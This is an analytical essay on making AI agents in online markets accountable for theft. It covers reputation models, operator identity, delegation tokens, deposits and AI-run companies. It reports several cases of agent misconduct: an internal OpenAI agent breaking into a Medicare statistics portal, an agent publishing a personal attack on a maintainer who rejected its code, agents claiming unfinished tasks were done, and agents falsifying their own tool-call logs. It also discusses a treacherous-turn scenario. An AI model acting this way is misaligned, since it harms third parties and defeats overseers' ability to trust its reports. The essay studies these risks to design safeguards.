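When β falls below about 0.914, temptation starts to rise with reputation instead of falling. At that value, a permanent stream of fees is worth about 11.7 times a single fee, the same as the theft. Theft does not pay immediately below this point. With a maximum volume of $100, even the most trusted agent stays honest until β falls below about 0.909.

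The earlier calculation for this market set the cost of abandoning an account at a flat $25, but here the cost depends on reputation. At β = 0.90, an agent entrusted with $100 per period gives up $5 and about $53 in future fees. The $58 total is more than twice the earlier cost but still less than the $64 gain. In this model, every theft damages the agent's reputation, whereas only 80% of thefts in the earlier market were traced to the right account. If some thefts go unnoticed, the agent must be more patient for reputation to deter it.

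A trade in accounts would make matters worse at β = 0.90, because thieves could outbid honest buyers. An account that attracts $100 per period is worth $60 to an honest buyer, but a buyer who plans to steal and leave would pay up to $70. At β = 0.95, the account is worth $120 to an honest buyer, which is more than the thief would pay.

The formula is exact only when reputations do not change. When Gatta and colleagues solved the full model by computer, the boundary between honesty and theft almost matched the formula if reputation moved about 0.1% of the way to its new value each period. At 10% or 20% per period, the boundary moved away from the formula, and temptation no longer always rose with reputation. A market where a few recent jobs determine an agent's rating would therefore need its own calculation. The researchers have not yet fitted the model to data from real agent markets, so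 nobody knows which values of β are typical.

Reputation also affects how hard an honest agent tries. Gatta and colleagues assume that the agent never steals, and find that it spends less on quality as its reputation score rises, because further improvement brings in less extra business. It spends more as its record grows, because a good score attracts more business when more evidence supports it.

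### Forced restart or a damaged name

After a theft, a market could let the agent continue under the same name with a worse rating, or close that name and make the agent start over under a new one. Gatta and colleagues find that forcing the agent to start over generally deters theft in more situations, because the agent loses more of its reputation.

Suppose an agent's level and maturity are both 0.9, and each period moves them 10% of the way to their new values. In the paper's numerical example, a theft counts as a rating of zero, which lowers the level to 0.81. Maturity does not fall, because the theft doesn't erase the earlier jobs. The agent's volume drops from 0.90 to about 0.86, so it keeps about 95% of its business. A forced restart would reduce the volume to 0.01.

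The restart deters theft because the operator loses its old name and gets almost no business under the new one, so this does not mean that a market benefits when new names are easy to get. An operator that can choose will keep a damaged name whenever it is worth more than a new one. To force a restart, the market has to detect the theft, link it to the name, close the account and prevent the operator from continuing under another established name.

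The comparison also depends on how ratings respond to theft. Gatta and colleagues prove their result for cases where the damaged name still has at least as much reputation as a new one, and they hold the value of future business fixed. When they drop the second assumption and solve the model by computer, the results generally agree with the proof. But if clients refused to deal with any name that had a theft on its record, the damaged name would be worth less than a new one, and a forced restart would be the milder penalty. A market that publishes a clear record of thefts may therefore have much the same effect as one that closes accounts. In both markets, a thief's best option is to take a new name, and the deterrent is how little business that name attracts.

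### When the newcomers are software

Dues often take the form of time and effort. A person must spend months earning a second good reputation, but an operator can have many copies of an agent earn reputations at the same time.

Suppose the market with $100 jobs limits newcomers to $10 jobs until they have completed 20. An operator registers 100 copies of an agent, which complete 2,000 small jobs honestly and earn $1,200 in fees. Clients now trust each of the 100 accounts with $100. If the operator then steals $70 through each account, it gets another $7,000. Closing the first account does not stop theft through the other 99 unless the market can link them. If small jobs are scarce, the operator can post its own and have its agents complete them, building their records without any work for real clients.

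This probation fails because it limits newcomers without making them lose anything. The dues in Friedman and Resnick's model are a loss for each name, so an operator with 100 names loses about 100 times as much as an operator with one. The model assumes, however, that every player is a separate person. When an operator's newcomer pays dues to another operator's veteran, it loses 2 units of payoff compared with cooperation. If the veteran belongs to the same operator, the operator gets 1 of those 2 units back. An operator that controls many of the veterans therefore loses less on each new name than an honest newcomer does. An entry fee shared among existing members has the same weakness, because an operator with half the accounts gets back half of every fee it pays. The market can avoid this by keeping the fee itself.

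The dues also have to be much larger here than in Friedman and Resnick's example, where players gain as much by cheating as they earn from one round of cooperation. In the market with $100 jobs, the gain from a theft is nearly eleven times the fee, and losing a name has to cost at least the $80 calculated earlier, or more than thirteen fees. If the market collects that as dues, an operator with hundreds of jobs will hardly notice, but an honest operator who wants to try five jobs would pay $80 to earn $30 and will stay away.

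Short-lived agents make the problem worse. In Friedman and Resnick's model, players lose about 0.5% of the possible payoff to dues if 1% of names leave each round, but 14% if a quarter leave. If more than half leave each round, even permanent names are not enough under the mild rule, because most cheats have left before anyone can retaliate. The extreme case is an agent that its operator creates for one job and then deletes. Rating that instance would be useless because it will never need another client.

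Large dues give operators a reason not to open a separate account for each short-lived agent. An operator that had to pay $80 for each of 1,000 agents would spend $80,000, so it would save money by running them all under one lasting account. A theft by any of them would then damage the record that brings in work for the rest. For honest operators, the shared account restores much of the continuity that the agents lack. A dishonest operator can still pay for a second account and keep it ready, and others in the market can link the two accounts only if they know who the operator is.

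Honest mistakes are another difficulty. In Friedman and Resnick's dues system, a veteran who makes a mistake has to start again as a newcomer. They prove that the system is stable for error rates below 10%, but the personal agents that Visa tested failed on 43% of their shopping trips. If clients can't distinguish failure from cheating, agents like these would keep losing their reputations without having cheated. The market could penalize only clear violations such as missing money, but then an agent could deliberately do poor work and pass it off as a mistake.

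## Tying an agent to a person or firm that can be held to account

Most ways of escaping a bad reputation work only while the operator behind an account is unidentified. A market that identified operators could close all of an operator's accounts at once and fine the operator after the agent was gone. Arbel and colleagues compare identifying operators to the know-your-customer rules in finance, which tie transactions to identifiable people so that banks can detect fraud and money laundering.

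### From an action to an operator

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving each instance of an AI system an ID, much as each aircraft has a tail number linked to its maintenance and incident records. The ID would contain a unique identifier and other information that might help people dealing with the instance, such as test results, past incidents and the name of the company running it. The identifier could have one part shared by all instances of the system and another unique to each instance.

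An ID is useful only if it is hard to fake. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, inventing one in a trusted company's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different instance. Encrypted connections prevent alteration on the way, and digital signatures prevent invented IDs, because only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, while anyone with the matching public key can check it. To prevent a genuine ID from being attached to a different instance, the system has to bind the ID to each output of the instance it belongs to, so that a copied ID does not match another agent's messages.

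Suppose a firm called Delta registers as an operator in the market with $100 jobs. The market checks the firm's papers and stores its public key. Delta then starts an instance with the identifier delta-translator:0037 and signs a delegation, a statement that this instance may accept jobs worth up to $100 on Delta's behalf until Friday. The instance presents the delegation with every request, and the market logs the request, the time and the identifier. If $70 disappears, the market finds the transfer in its log and traces it to Delta through the identifier and the delegation. It can then revoke the delegation, so that later requests fail, and fine Delta.

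This arrangement provides attribution and continuity, because Delta still exists after instance 0037 has ended. If Delta also has money that the market or a court can take, the $100 fine from the earlier example is enough to deter theft. The arrangement doesn't improve detection, since somebody still has to notice that the money is missing.

The market should keep the log itself, because agents can misreport what they did. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with and trying to break agents that had email accounts, a chat service and control of their own virtual computers. In several cases, an agent reported completing a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not. Even an accurate log shows only which instance acted. If a document with false payment instructions misled instance 0037 into making a transfer,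 the transfer would still carry a valid identifier.

Revocation works better with a shared ID than with separate accounts. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that recommends films and products across many services and begins to spam discussion forums. One forum can cancel the agent's access key, but the agent can keep spamming the others. With a common ID, all the forums can report the same agent to the company that runs it, which can shut it down. How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how services check delegations. If a delegation lasts an hour and a service checks only its signature and expiry time, someone who has stolen it may be able to use it for up to an hour after it is revoked.

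All of this relies on digital signatures, so an identity system needs a way to replace its signature method if someone finds a weakness in it.

### Delegation instead of a shared password

The American bank customers who gave agents their passwords did the opposite of what Delta does. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation, because the service cannot tell the agent from the user. It recommends using an access token, a piece of data that a service accepts in place of a password. The token would name both the agent and the user who authorized it. A bank could then see that an agent had made a transfer and for whom, and could block the agent without locking out the customer.

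*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes building such tokens on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which many websites already use to let people sign in with an account from another company. Users could set limits in one place that apply to all their agents. Building on existing standards makes adoption easier. But those standards assume that a person is present to give consent and that authority passes only once, from the user to one application, whereas agents often pass work on to other agents.

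*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes rules for these chains. A service must check every step, and no agent may pass on more authority than it holds. The proposal also recommends time limits. If Delta authorizes its lead agent to spend $100 by Friday, the lead agent can authorize a helper to spend $30 by tonight, but not $150. These rules limit what each helper can spend, but not necessarily their total spending. Ten helpers each authorized to spend $100 could spend $1,000 unless someone tracks their combined spending against Delta's original limit.

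Current practice falls short of these rules. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain of agents trace authority back to the person who started the chain. Official work is also at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and Shapira and colleagues report that its priorities include agent identity, authorization and security.

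The agent also has to recognize its operator. Shapira and colleagues documented one case in which someone impersonated an agent's owner, and they found that several agents followed instructions from people who did not own them. If an agent obeys anyone who uses its operator's name, its actions trace back to an operator who never gave the order. Operators could prevent this by signing their instructions as well as the delegation.

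### The three registries of ERC-8004

A registry of AI agents is only as reliable as its checks on who registers. *AICID* (2026) proposes a registry for AI systems that write scientific papers. Each record would list the model and its version, the date of creation and a human operator. The operator would have to log in through ORCID, an ID system for researchers, but the login shows only that someone controls an ORCID account unless ORCID has checked who that person is.

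The largest experiment so far lets anyone register an agent without approval or any check on the operator. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for registering agents on blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. The standard went live on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, in January 2026.

ERC-8004 has three registries. The Identity Registry issues each agent a numbered token, a ledger entry that one address owns and can transfer to another. The token points to a file that describes the agent and how to reach it. The Reputation Registry records ratings from clients. The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as having someone else rerun the job.

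In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and reputation record on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents but no working Validation Registry, the strongest of the three checks.

| Finding by Xiong and colleagues | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
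| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The software stops an agent's owner from rating it from the owner's registered address, but the owner can put a little money into a new address and post the rating from there. To find such cases, Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers whose addresses had received their first funds from the same source. A shared source suggests that one person controls the addresses but doesn't prove it, since strangers who use the same currency exchange can also share a first funder. However, the largest groups also rated many agents in sequence with the same scores and labels, which looks much more like automation than independent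 customers.

The Ethereum standard *ERC 8004* warns that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputation of fake agents, and leaves it to others to build systems that decide which reviewers to trust. Xiong and colleagues found that such systems did not yet exist. They recommend limiting the influence of each principal (the person or firm behind the addresses) instead of each address. That would require either an attested identity or a reliable way to group addresses by owner, which the registry does not provide.

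### Why a lasting token is not a lasting owner

An ERC-8004 token can stay on the ledger indefinitely, and its number never changes. Gatta and colleagues call this protocol identity. ERC-8004 does not provide what they call economic identity, a link to someone who bears the consequences.

The owner of a token can sell it, and the agent's ratings go with it because they are attached to the agent's number. A new operator can therefore take over a good record that somebody else earned. The standard clears the agent's payment address when the token changes hands, which stops the previous owner from receiving the agent's income but does not warn clients that the operator has changed. As with the trade in accounts described earlier, thieves could sometimes outbid honest buyers.

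Transfers are common for ordinary reasons too. Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 new tokens on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Anyone who treated the first owner as the operator would have been wrong about nearly all of them. Another address on Ethereum received 2,500 tokens and one on BNB Smart Chain received 3,200, and the researchers found too little evidence to link either address to a project. If one of those agents stole from a client, the ledger would keep a permanent record of the theft but would not identify the person or firm to fine.

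*Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) identifies two patterns behind inflated registrations. Either one owner address has many agents, or many addresses appear to serve one agent. A cap on agents per address would stop only the first pattern, because new addresses are free. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, its model or software version, its permitted tasks, its authority over a wallet and its past behaviour. A market could store all of this in ERC-8004's description file, but the entry would be meaningless unless someone verified the operator.

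### Rules against escape by copying

Chan and colleagues propose recording each instance's lineage by linking its ID to the IDs of the instances it came from and the instances it created. If a user reloads a saved conversation, the instance keeps its old ID. If the conversation splits into two branches, each branch gets its own ID with a link to their common ancestor. A fine-tuned model gets a new system identifier that links to the original, so "Model A.1" could be traced to "Model A" even if the developer released it to escape the earlier model's record.

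Chan and colleagues give the example of a user whose agent creates sub-agents with several AI companies and directs them to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records an ID with every call, and the police use the IDs to trace the calls back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues admit that the police might also find the user by tracing internet addresses, so in this case the IDs might only save time.

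A user can easily break lineage from outside the system by copying the text of an old conversation into a new instance, because no link between the two is recorded. The company running the model could look for such copies by comparing all of a user's conversations, but Chan and colleagues think this is so invasive that it may be justified only in high-stakes settings.

A second approach makes penalties harder to escape. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, gives an agent one main identity that links to its registrations on several blockchains. A penalty incurred through one registration stays on the main identity even after the owner removes the link, while good ratings count only as long as the link is active. This prevents an owner from dropping a bad record and keeping the good ones, but the owner can still start again by abandoning the main identity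 too.

Identities that owners cannot transfer would probably reduce the trade in reputations without ending it. RNWY, a company that sells such identities to agents already on ERC-8004, says that they stay with the owner's wallet. But whoever has a wallet's secret key controls the wallet, and an owner can sell the key. The buyer takes some risk, because the seller may have kept a copy.

A market that has verified its operators can also put all new agents of a sanctioned operator on probation. The earlier probation scheme failed because an operator could take 100 copies through it at the same time. If the market knows that one operator runs them all, it can apply a single limit to the whole fleet. In the earlier example, an expected loss of $20 could deter thefts of up to $26, so the market could limit the agents' combined holdings to $26 until they had rebuilt a record. A sanctioned firm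 might still set up a new company, so the market would also have to check who owns and controls each firm that registers.

### OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, and it retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare website.

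OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a review that covered billions of agent runs. On September 10, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email and 92 days after the break-in.

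Once OpenAI came forward, nobody had to work out whose agent it was. The company described how the agent got in, offered supporting evidence and reported no sign that the agent had reached patient-level records or personal information. Services Australia could then investigate and repair the flaw, and the government had a company to question.

However, identification came from OpenAI's own records and its decision to disclose them. An ID system would probably not have helped the portal, because the agent got in through the public reporting interface, which had no login that could have asked for a credential. Knowing the operator also did not make the response quick. OpenAI took at least 29 days to email the agency after documenting the incident.

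The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". A reporting deadline could shorten the delay between discovery and notification. It would do less to shorten the weeks before OpenAI discovered the breach, unless the law also required companies to monitor their agents more closely.

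### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, and the agent published a blog post attacking him by name. Shambaugh, who wrote about the incident on his own blog, could see the agent's account and post but could not tell who was running the agent. Someone later came forward anonymously as the operator.

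The agent used the same name when it submitted the rejected code and when it published the blog post, so Shambaugh could link the two and respond in public. That was enough to warn other maintainers, but the name didn't identify anyone he could hold liable, and the same person could start another agent under a different name. The operator came forward by choice, as OpenAI did with its disclosure, but unlike the operator, OpenAI could not disappear afterwards.

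If the account had been tied to a verified operator, Shambaugh could have contacted the operator and a court could have summoned them. Verification might not have prevented the post, because even if a code-hosting site requires credentials from agents that submit code, an agent can publish its complaint on any website that doesn't require them. Both sites would have to require credentials to tie the code submission and the post to the same person.

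### False names and privately run models

An operator can use somebody else's identity. Chan and colleagues expect people to hesitate before lending an ID, since the borrower could damage their reputation, but this offers little protection if the lender has no reputation or money to lose. In the market with $100 jobs, abandoning an account costs $25 and has to cost at least $80 to deter theft, so renting an identity has to cost at least $55. If a stranger will register an account for $30, the operator can still profit from a single theft. Making the registered person liable for thefts should raise the price, except among people who have nothing a court could take.

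Fake IDs can also harm innocent people. Chan and colleagues warn that an attacker's agent could pose as someone else's, and that the victim may lack the expertise to show what went wrong. They recommend that investigators not treat an ID as conclusive evidence. A market could follow this advice by freezing the money at once but letting the operator dispute that the agent was theirs before imposing a fine.

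Privately run models present a different difficulty. When an agent uses a model on a company's servers, the company has the customer's account and payment details. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer without such an account. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested used OpenClaw, free software that works with both hosted and privately run models, and some ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model.

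Services can check agents before letting them in. A bank can refuse large payments from an agent without a verified operator, whichever model it uses. Chan and colleagues suggest a service that issues IDs automatically, as Let's Encrypt issues security certificates to websites, so that people who run their own agents can get IDs easily. But unless the issuer checks who is applying, dishonest operators can get IDs just as easily and replace any they abandon. Entry checks also don't stop agents that break in, as the one at the Medicare portal did.

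### Loss of privacy

An agent that books a person's travel, buys their medicine and answers their letters leaves a detailed record of their life. If it presents the same ID everywhere, services can combine their logs, much as advertisers use cookies to follow people between websites. Chan and colleagues add that the times and details of an agent's actions may reveal its user even if the ID contains no name. A thief could steal the database that connects IDs to users, and a government could force a company to hand it over. Services might also rank users by their records and unfairly refuse to serve some.

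The people who run a market need to know that an agent has a verified operator, that the operator is not hiding other accounts, and that someone can find the operator after a serious violation. They do not need to show every client who the operator is. Friedman and Resnick's once-only names meet the first two needs without revealing anyone's identity, but their blind signatures are designed to prevent even the issuer from connecting a name to a person. The market can therefore ban a name and keep its owner out, but no one can identify the owner from the name in order to sue.

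For lawsuits and fines, an intermediary has to keep a record linking the agent to its user and reveal it under stated conditions, such as a court order. Chan and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which only government authorities can see who the user is. Such arrangements protect the user from clients and other traders, but not from a dishonest intermediary or an oppressive government.

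The loss of privacy is easier to justify where an agent can do more damage. Chan and colleagues would introduce IDs first for large financial transactions and services that let agents contact people. They would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps at a limited rate. An agent could then do a $5 translation without naming its operator, but might have to name one before holding $100 of a client's money.

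### Acts the operator could not foresee

Even if an agent can always be traced to its operator, the operator may have neither wanted nor expected what the agent did. OpenAI's agent was supposed to research medical spending, and the company has said that the breach was unintentional. If an operator could not have foreseen a particular act, the threat of punishment could not have changed how it handled that act.

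Holding operators to account can still change the precautions they take in general. OpenAI may not have foreseen a break-in at this particular portal, but it chose to run an agent without the usual safeguards and with access to outside websites. Australia's review asked the government to look at options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Such offences usually concern whether a firm took reasonable precautions, so prosecutors need not show that it intended the harm. An operator could respond by restricting which sites its agents can reach and checking their logs sooner.

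This argument is weaker when several operators each control part of a chain. Signed delegations can record that Delta's agent hired a helper, which hired another from a different firm, but not which firm could have prevented the theft. A market could make the first operator answerable to the client for the whole job and let it recover the money from the others. Delta would then have a reason to hire only agents with verified operators, but a small firm might be unable to pay for a large loss further down the chain.

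Some harm will remain even when every operator takes reasonable care. Arbel and colleagues propose penalizing the agent itself for that harm, which requires that the agent have something to lose.

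## Deposits and legal entities that give an agent something to lose

An operator with nothing at stake can ignore a fine. A market can create a stake by taking a deposit before work begins, and the law could create one by letting AI agents run companies that own property. With a deposit, the market already holds the money when it discovers a theft, so it doesn't have to find the thief. Ship arrest, which Leibo and colleagues take as a model, works the same way because the court holds the ship even if shell companies hide its owner.

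### A $55 deposit

In the market with $100 jobs, a traced thief must lose at least $80, but abandoning an account costs only $25. A deposit of $55 makes up the difference. Because the market traces 80% of thefts, the expected loss is then 0.8 × ($25 + $55) = $64, which equals the gain from a theft.

An honest operator gets its deposit back when it leaves, so a deposit is much cheaper than $80 in dues. Locking up $55 for a month costs the operator about 46 cents if it could otherwise earn 10% a year. But it does need to have the $55, about nine times the fee for one job.

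The deposit has to grow with the amount of money an operator holds. If a single $55 deposit covered 100 agents with one job each, the operator could steal $7,000 and forfeit only $55. The market also has to keep the deposit until clients have had time to notice a theft, since an operator that has withdrawn it loses nothing.

A deposit that deters theft may be too small to compensate the client for the $70 loss. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) models the penalties that AI providers can credibly promise to pay. In this model, the promised penalty must be at least the value the client has at stake divided by the chance of proving a failure, which here is $70 / 0.8 = $87.50. It cannot exceed the amount the client could collect or the multiple of the stake that a court would enforce. If courts enforce at most twice the stake, no enforceable penalty can compensate clients when fewer than half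 of all failures can be proved.

### Deposits on top of a reputation

An operator with a good reputation already has something to lose, so the market can ask it for less. Gatta and colleagues add a deposit to their model of reputation. The agent deposits a share κ of the money that clients entrust to it and loses the deposit if it steals. Each deposited dollar also costs the agent an amount a per period, because it cannot use the money elsewhere. When reputations change very slowly, the effect of reputation on temptation depends on the sign of

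(θ − κ)(1 − β) − f + aκ

As before, θ is the share of the money that the agent can steal, f is the fee, and β is the discount factor. A better reputation makes theft more tempting only if the result is positive.

With θ at 0.7, f at 0.06 and β at 0.90, the result without a deposit is 0.01, and theft pays for agents entrusted with more than about $45 per period. A 30% deposit that costs 2 cents per dollar per period (κ = 0.3, a = 0.02) changes the result to

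0.4 × 0.1 − 0.06 + 0.006 = −0.014

With the deposit, an agent earns more from honest work than from theft at every level of reputation. The negative sign means the temptation to steal falls as reputation rises, and the $5 cost of re-entry makes theft unprofitable even for agents with almost no reputation. An agent entrusted with $100 per period can expect $54.00 from honest work and $35.49 from stealing once and restarting, compared with $60.00 and $65.54 without the deposit.

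A deposit of about 7% would be just enough for this agent. A theft already costs it about $58 in re-entry expenses and lost future fees, so the deposit only has to add about $7. In the earlier calculation, the deposit had to be $55 because an abandoned account was worth only $25 and a fifth of thefts went untraced.

### When a deposit costs too much

The 30% deposit reduces the value of honest work by a tenth. When deposits cost more to maintain, raising them can make theft more tempting for agents with a lot of business, because an honest agent bears the cost every period, whereas a thief forfeits the deposit once. At β = 0.975, for example, a cost of 5 cents per dollar per period has a present value of $2, so keeping a dollar on deposit forever costs twice as much as forfeiting it. In general, a larger deposit can have this effect when a, the cost per dollar per period, is greater than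 1 − β.

Gatta and colleagues prove that, in the slow-update limit, a larger deposit never turns an honest agent into a thief as long as a is smaller than f, so more temptation does not necessarily lead to more theft. When they solved the full model by computer, larger deposits generally narrowed the range of reputations at which theft is profitable.

They leave more expensive deposits to future work, but their formulas show that such deposits could encourage theft. Suppose an agent must deposit 60% of the value of its business, at a cost of 10 cents per dollar per period. On $100 of business, the deposit costs $6, which is the agent's whole fee, so honest work earns nothing. An agent that steals $70, forfeits the $60 deposit and pays $5 to re-enter gains $5. At β = 0.95, the same agent would have stayed honest with no deposit.

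A market can lower the cost by paying interest on deposits or accepting assets that have few other uses. Gatta and colleagues find that honest agents spend less on quality as the deposit rises, which gives the market a reason to keep deposits small. High deposits also exclude operators with little cash or expensive credit, even honest ones. A large firm can probably borrow $55,000 to cover 1,000 jobs at a lower interest rate than a student can borrow $55 to cover one.

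### Who decides that an operator has lost its deposit

A market that judges its own cases has a conflict of interest. If it keeps forfeited deposits, it profits whenever it finds an operator guilty. If most of its income comes from a few large operators, it has a reason to acquit them.

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, designed a system that uses mostly fixed rules to decide whether an agent has broken a promise. The agent's provider registers a promise that the agent will follow a rule, such as emailing only people on a list. The provider backs the promise with money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out under set conditions. Code in the harness logs every tool call and sends the user a signed fingerprint of the log after each entry. A user who suspects a violation posts a bond and files a claim,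 and the provider has three days to give the log to an independent verifier. The verifier checks the log against the fingerprints and tests whether the logged calls broke the rule. If they did, or if the provider withheld or altered the log, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise the provider receives the bond.

The fingerprints are needed because agents sometimes falsify records. Hua and colleagues cite METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which investigated an attack by OpenAI agents on the Hugging Face platform. Agents had altered the results of their own tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed.

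In tests on three benchmarks, the system found a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, so the $55 deposit would have to be about $76. When the harness also recorded details such as user approvals in a fixed format, the rate rose to 79.8%, at which $55 would be almost exactly right. Detection rates varied widely across the tests. The system caught over 90% of successful attacks on one benchmark, where the researchers could write rules against known attacks, such as a ban on sending a particular phishing link. On customer-service tasks with the original records, it caught only 16% to 19% of the runs with violations. At 16%, the deposit would have to be nearly $370.

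The system also raised false alarms in 6.7% of the runs without violations. If the market took $55 from honest operators that often, they would lose an average of about $3.70 per job out of a $6 fee. The actual loss would be lower because a client has to file a claim first, but the chance of winning $55 gives clients a reason to file one.

Many violations don't fit a rule that software can check. Hua and colleagues contrast "never send money to account 183509" with a ban on paying people the user doesn't like. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) therefore proposes different ways to assess different harms. If an agent deletes too much of a database and a backup restores most of it, signed records can establish the remaining loss, and the deposit pays for it. If the records are incomplete or the harm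 is a matter of opinion, arbitrators decide. The system doesn't cover leaked data, irreversible payments or damaged reputations. That would exclude a stolen $70 that nobody can recover, although a market with records of how much each agent holds could still cover such a theft with a deposit.

Their automatic route accepts a claim unless someone challenges it in time, so it depends on challengers having an incentive to check. Suppose a challenger gains $20 by exposing a false claim, loses $20 by disputing a true one, and spends $10 on checking. A challenge is worthwhile only if the challenger is at least 75% sure that the claim is false. If checking costs $20, a challenge is never worthwhile. False claims may therefore succeed when the sums are too small to justify checking.

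A blockchain is useful here only if the parties can't agree on someone to hold the money. In a test with simulated database failures, Bindschaedler and colleagues found that their system and an ordinary escrow account covered losses equally well. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a common standard for escrow, collateral, claims and reimbursement in agents' jobs. Different markets could use the standard with their own methods of estimating risk.

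Even a perfect judge can't tell whether the victim of a broken promise is real. Hua and colleagues warn that a provider can make its agent break a promise to an account the provider controls, then collect its own deposit before real users file claims. Users would see that the reserve was empty, but too late for those whose jobs were already under way. A separate deposit for each job would prevent this, because a false claim on one job could not take the money behind another, but it would tie up more of the provider's capital.

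### Companies that AI agents run

These deposits belong to the operator or provider, so they deter people. An agent that diverts money for a plan of its own may not care that its operator loses $55. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could deposit computing time and forfeit it if they break a contract. An agent needs computing time to do anything, but the law doesn't currently let it own any.

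Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. Its owners must disclose their identities, and a sale takes effect only once it is publicly recorded. The A-corp can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The owners give an AI manager a digital certificate with a secret key. The manager can then give other agents limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. An action counts as the A-corp's only if it carries a valid signature. If an agent misuses its permission, the A-corp pays and cannot argue that the agent exceeded its orders, because the agent has no legal status separate from the A-corp's.

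Suppose an A-corp with $5,000 runs 100 copies of a translation agent, and one of them steals $70. A court can take the $70 and a fine from the A-corp's account without finding out which copy did it. The A-corp then has less money for the computing power its copies rely on.

Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to become units with coherent goals, without anyone having to examine the models. They start from the "resource constraint thesis" that an agent needs money, energy and above all computing power to achieve any goal. The AI manager therefore has a reason to protect the A-corp's resources from agents that would use them for something else. In their example, one copy of Claude controls an A-corp and has to book a flight to Istanbul. Another copy, which has to book a flight to Copenhagen, asks for access to the A-corp. The first copy might let the second research cars to the airport but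 not spend money. It would give broad powers only to agents it was confident shared its goals.

Some managers will choose badly, and Arbel and colleagues expect those managers' A-corps to waste money on conflicting projects, run out of computing power and disappear. The surviving A-corps would mostly behave like single agents, so a fine would fall on the entity that has the goals.

### Weak points in the argument

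An A-corp can lose only the assets it holds, however carefully its manager guards the key, and its owners decide how much to leave in it. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that owners who dislike how the AI manager spends money might take all the assets as dividends and close the company.

The resource constraint may also be weaker for short jobs. An agent that only has to finish a job by Friday may not need the A-corp to have money on Monday. If the operator supplies the computing power, the agent can keep running after the A-corp's account is empty. Arbel and colleagues reply that sellers of computing power would prefer A-corps as customers because sellers could enforce contracts against them, and that the law should eventually require agents to register. Neither does much to constrain an open-weight model running on a computer that the operator already owns.

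Managers also have to judge other agents' goals. Arbel and colleagues suggest that a model might discover its own goals by introspection and infer that an exact copy shares them. They admit that this inference does not extend far beyond exact copies, because a different prompt can give the same model a different goal.

Selection is the weakest step, because it favours A-corps that make money, whether or not they obey the law. In the market without a deposit, a theft brings in $64 and costs $20 on average, so dishonest A-corps would grow faster than honest ones. Selection favours honest A-corps only if theft already loses money. Selection also works by letting A-corps fail, which may harm their clients, and another A-corp can use a failed one's model weights the next day.

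The A-corp would still be useful even if its agents never became coherent. It would hold money that a court can take, and it would connect many short-lived instances to one account with a known owner. The further claim that agents will sort themselves by their goals is an untested prediction. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal payoffs, but it doesn't provide evidence about how agents would organize a company.

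### Objections about feelings and power

Some critics of A-corps say that penalties work on people because people feel fear and pain, and that it is a mistake to attribute such feelings to software. Arbel and colleagues reply that even *E. coli* bacteria swim towards nutrients and away from toxins. This answers the objection about feelings, but it doesn't show whether a language model will give up $70 today because of a fine that may arrive next month, which takes more foresight than avoiding a toxin.

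Another objection is that owning property could help an AI system carry out a treacherous turn, in which it behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful goals openly. Arbel and colleagues argue that such a system would seek resources anyway, and that a court can see and confiscate what an A-corp owns. A legal way to acquire resources would also make breaking the law less attractive, and other A-corps that benefit from trade would have a reason to stop one that threatened it. These replies are convincing if the system expects to remain within reach of the courts. A system that expects to escape them would care little about losing the A-corp's assets, and Arbel and colleagues accept that A-corps cannot solve this problem alone.

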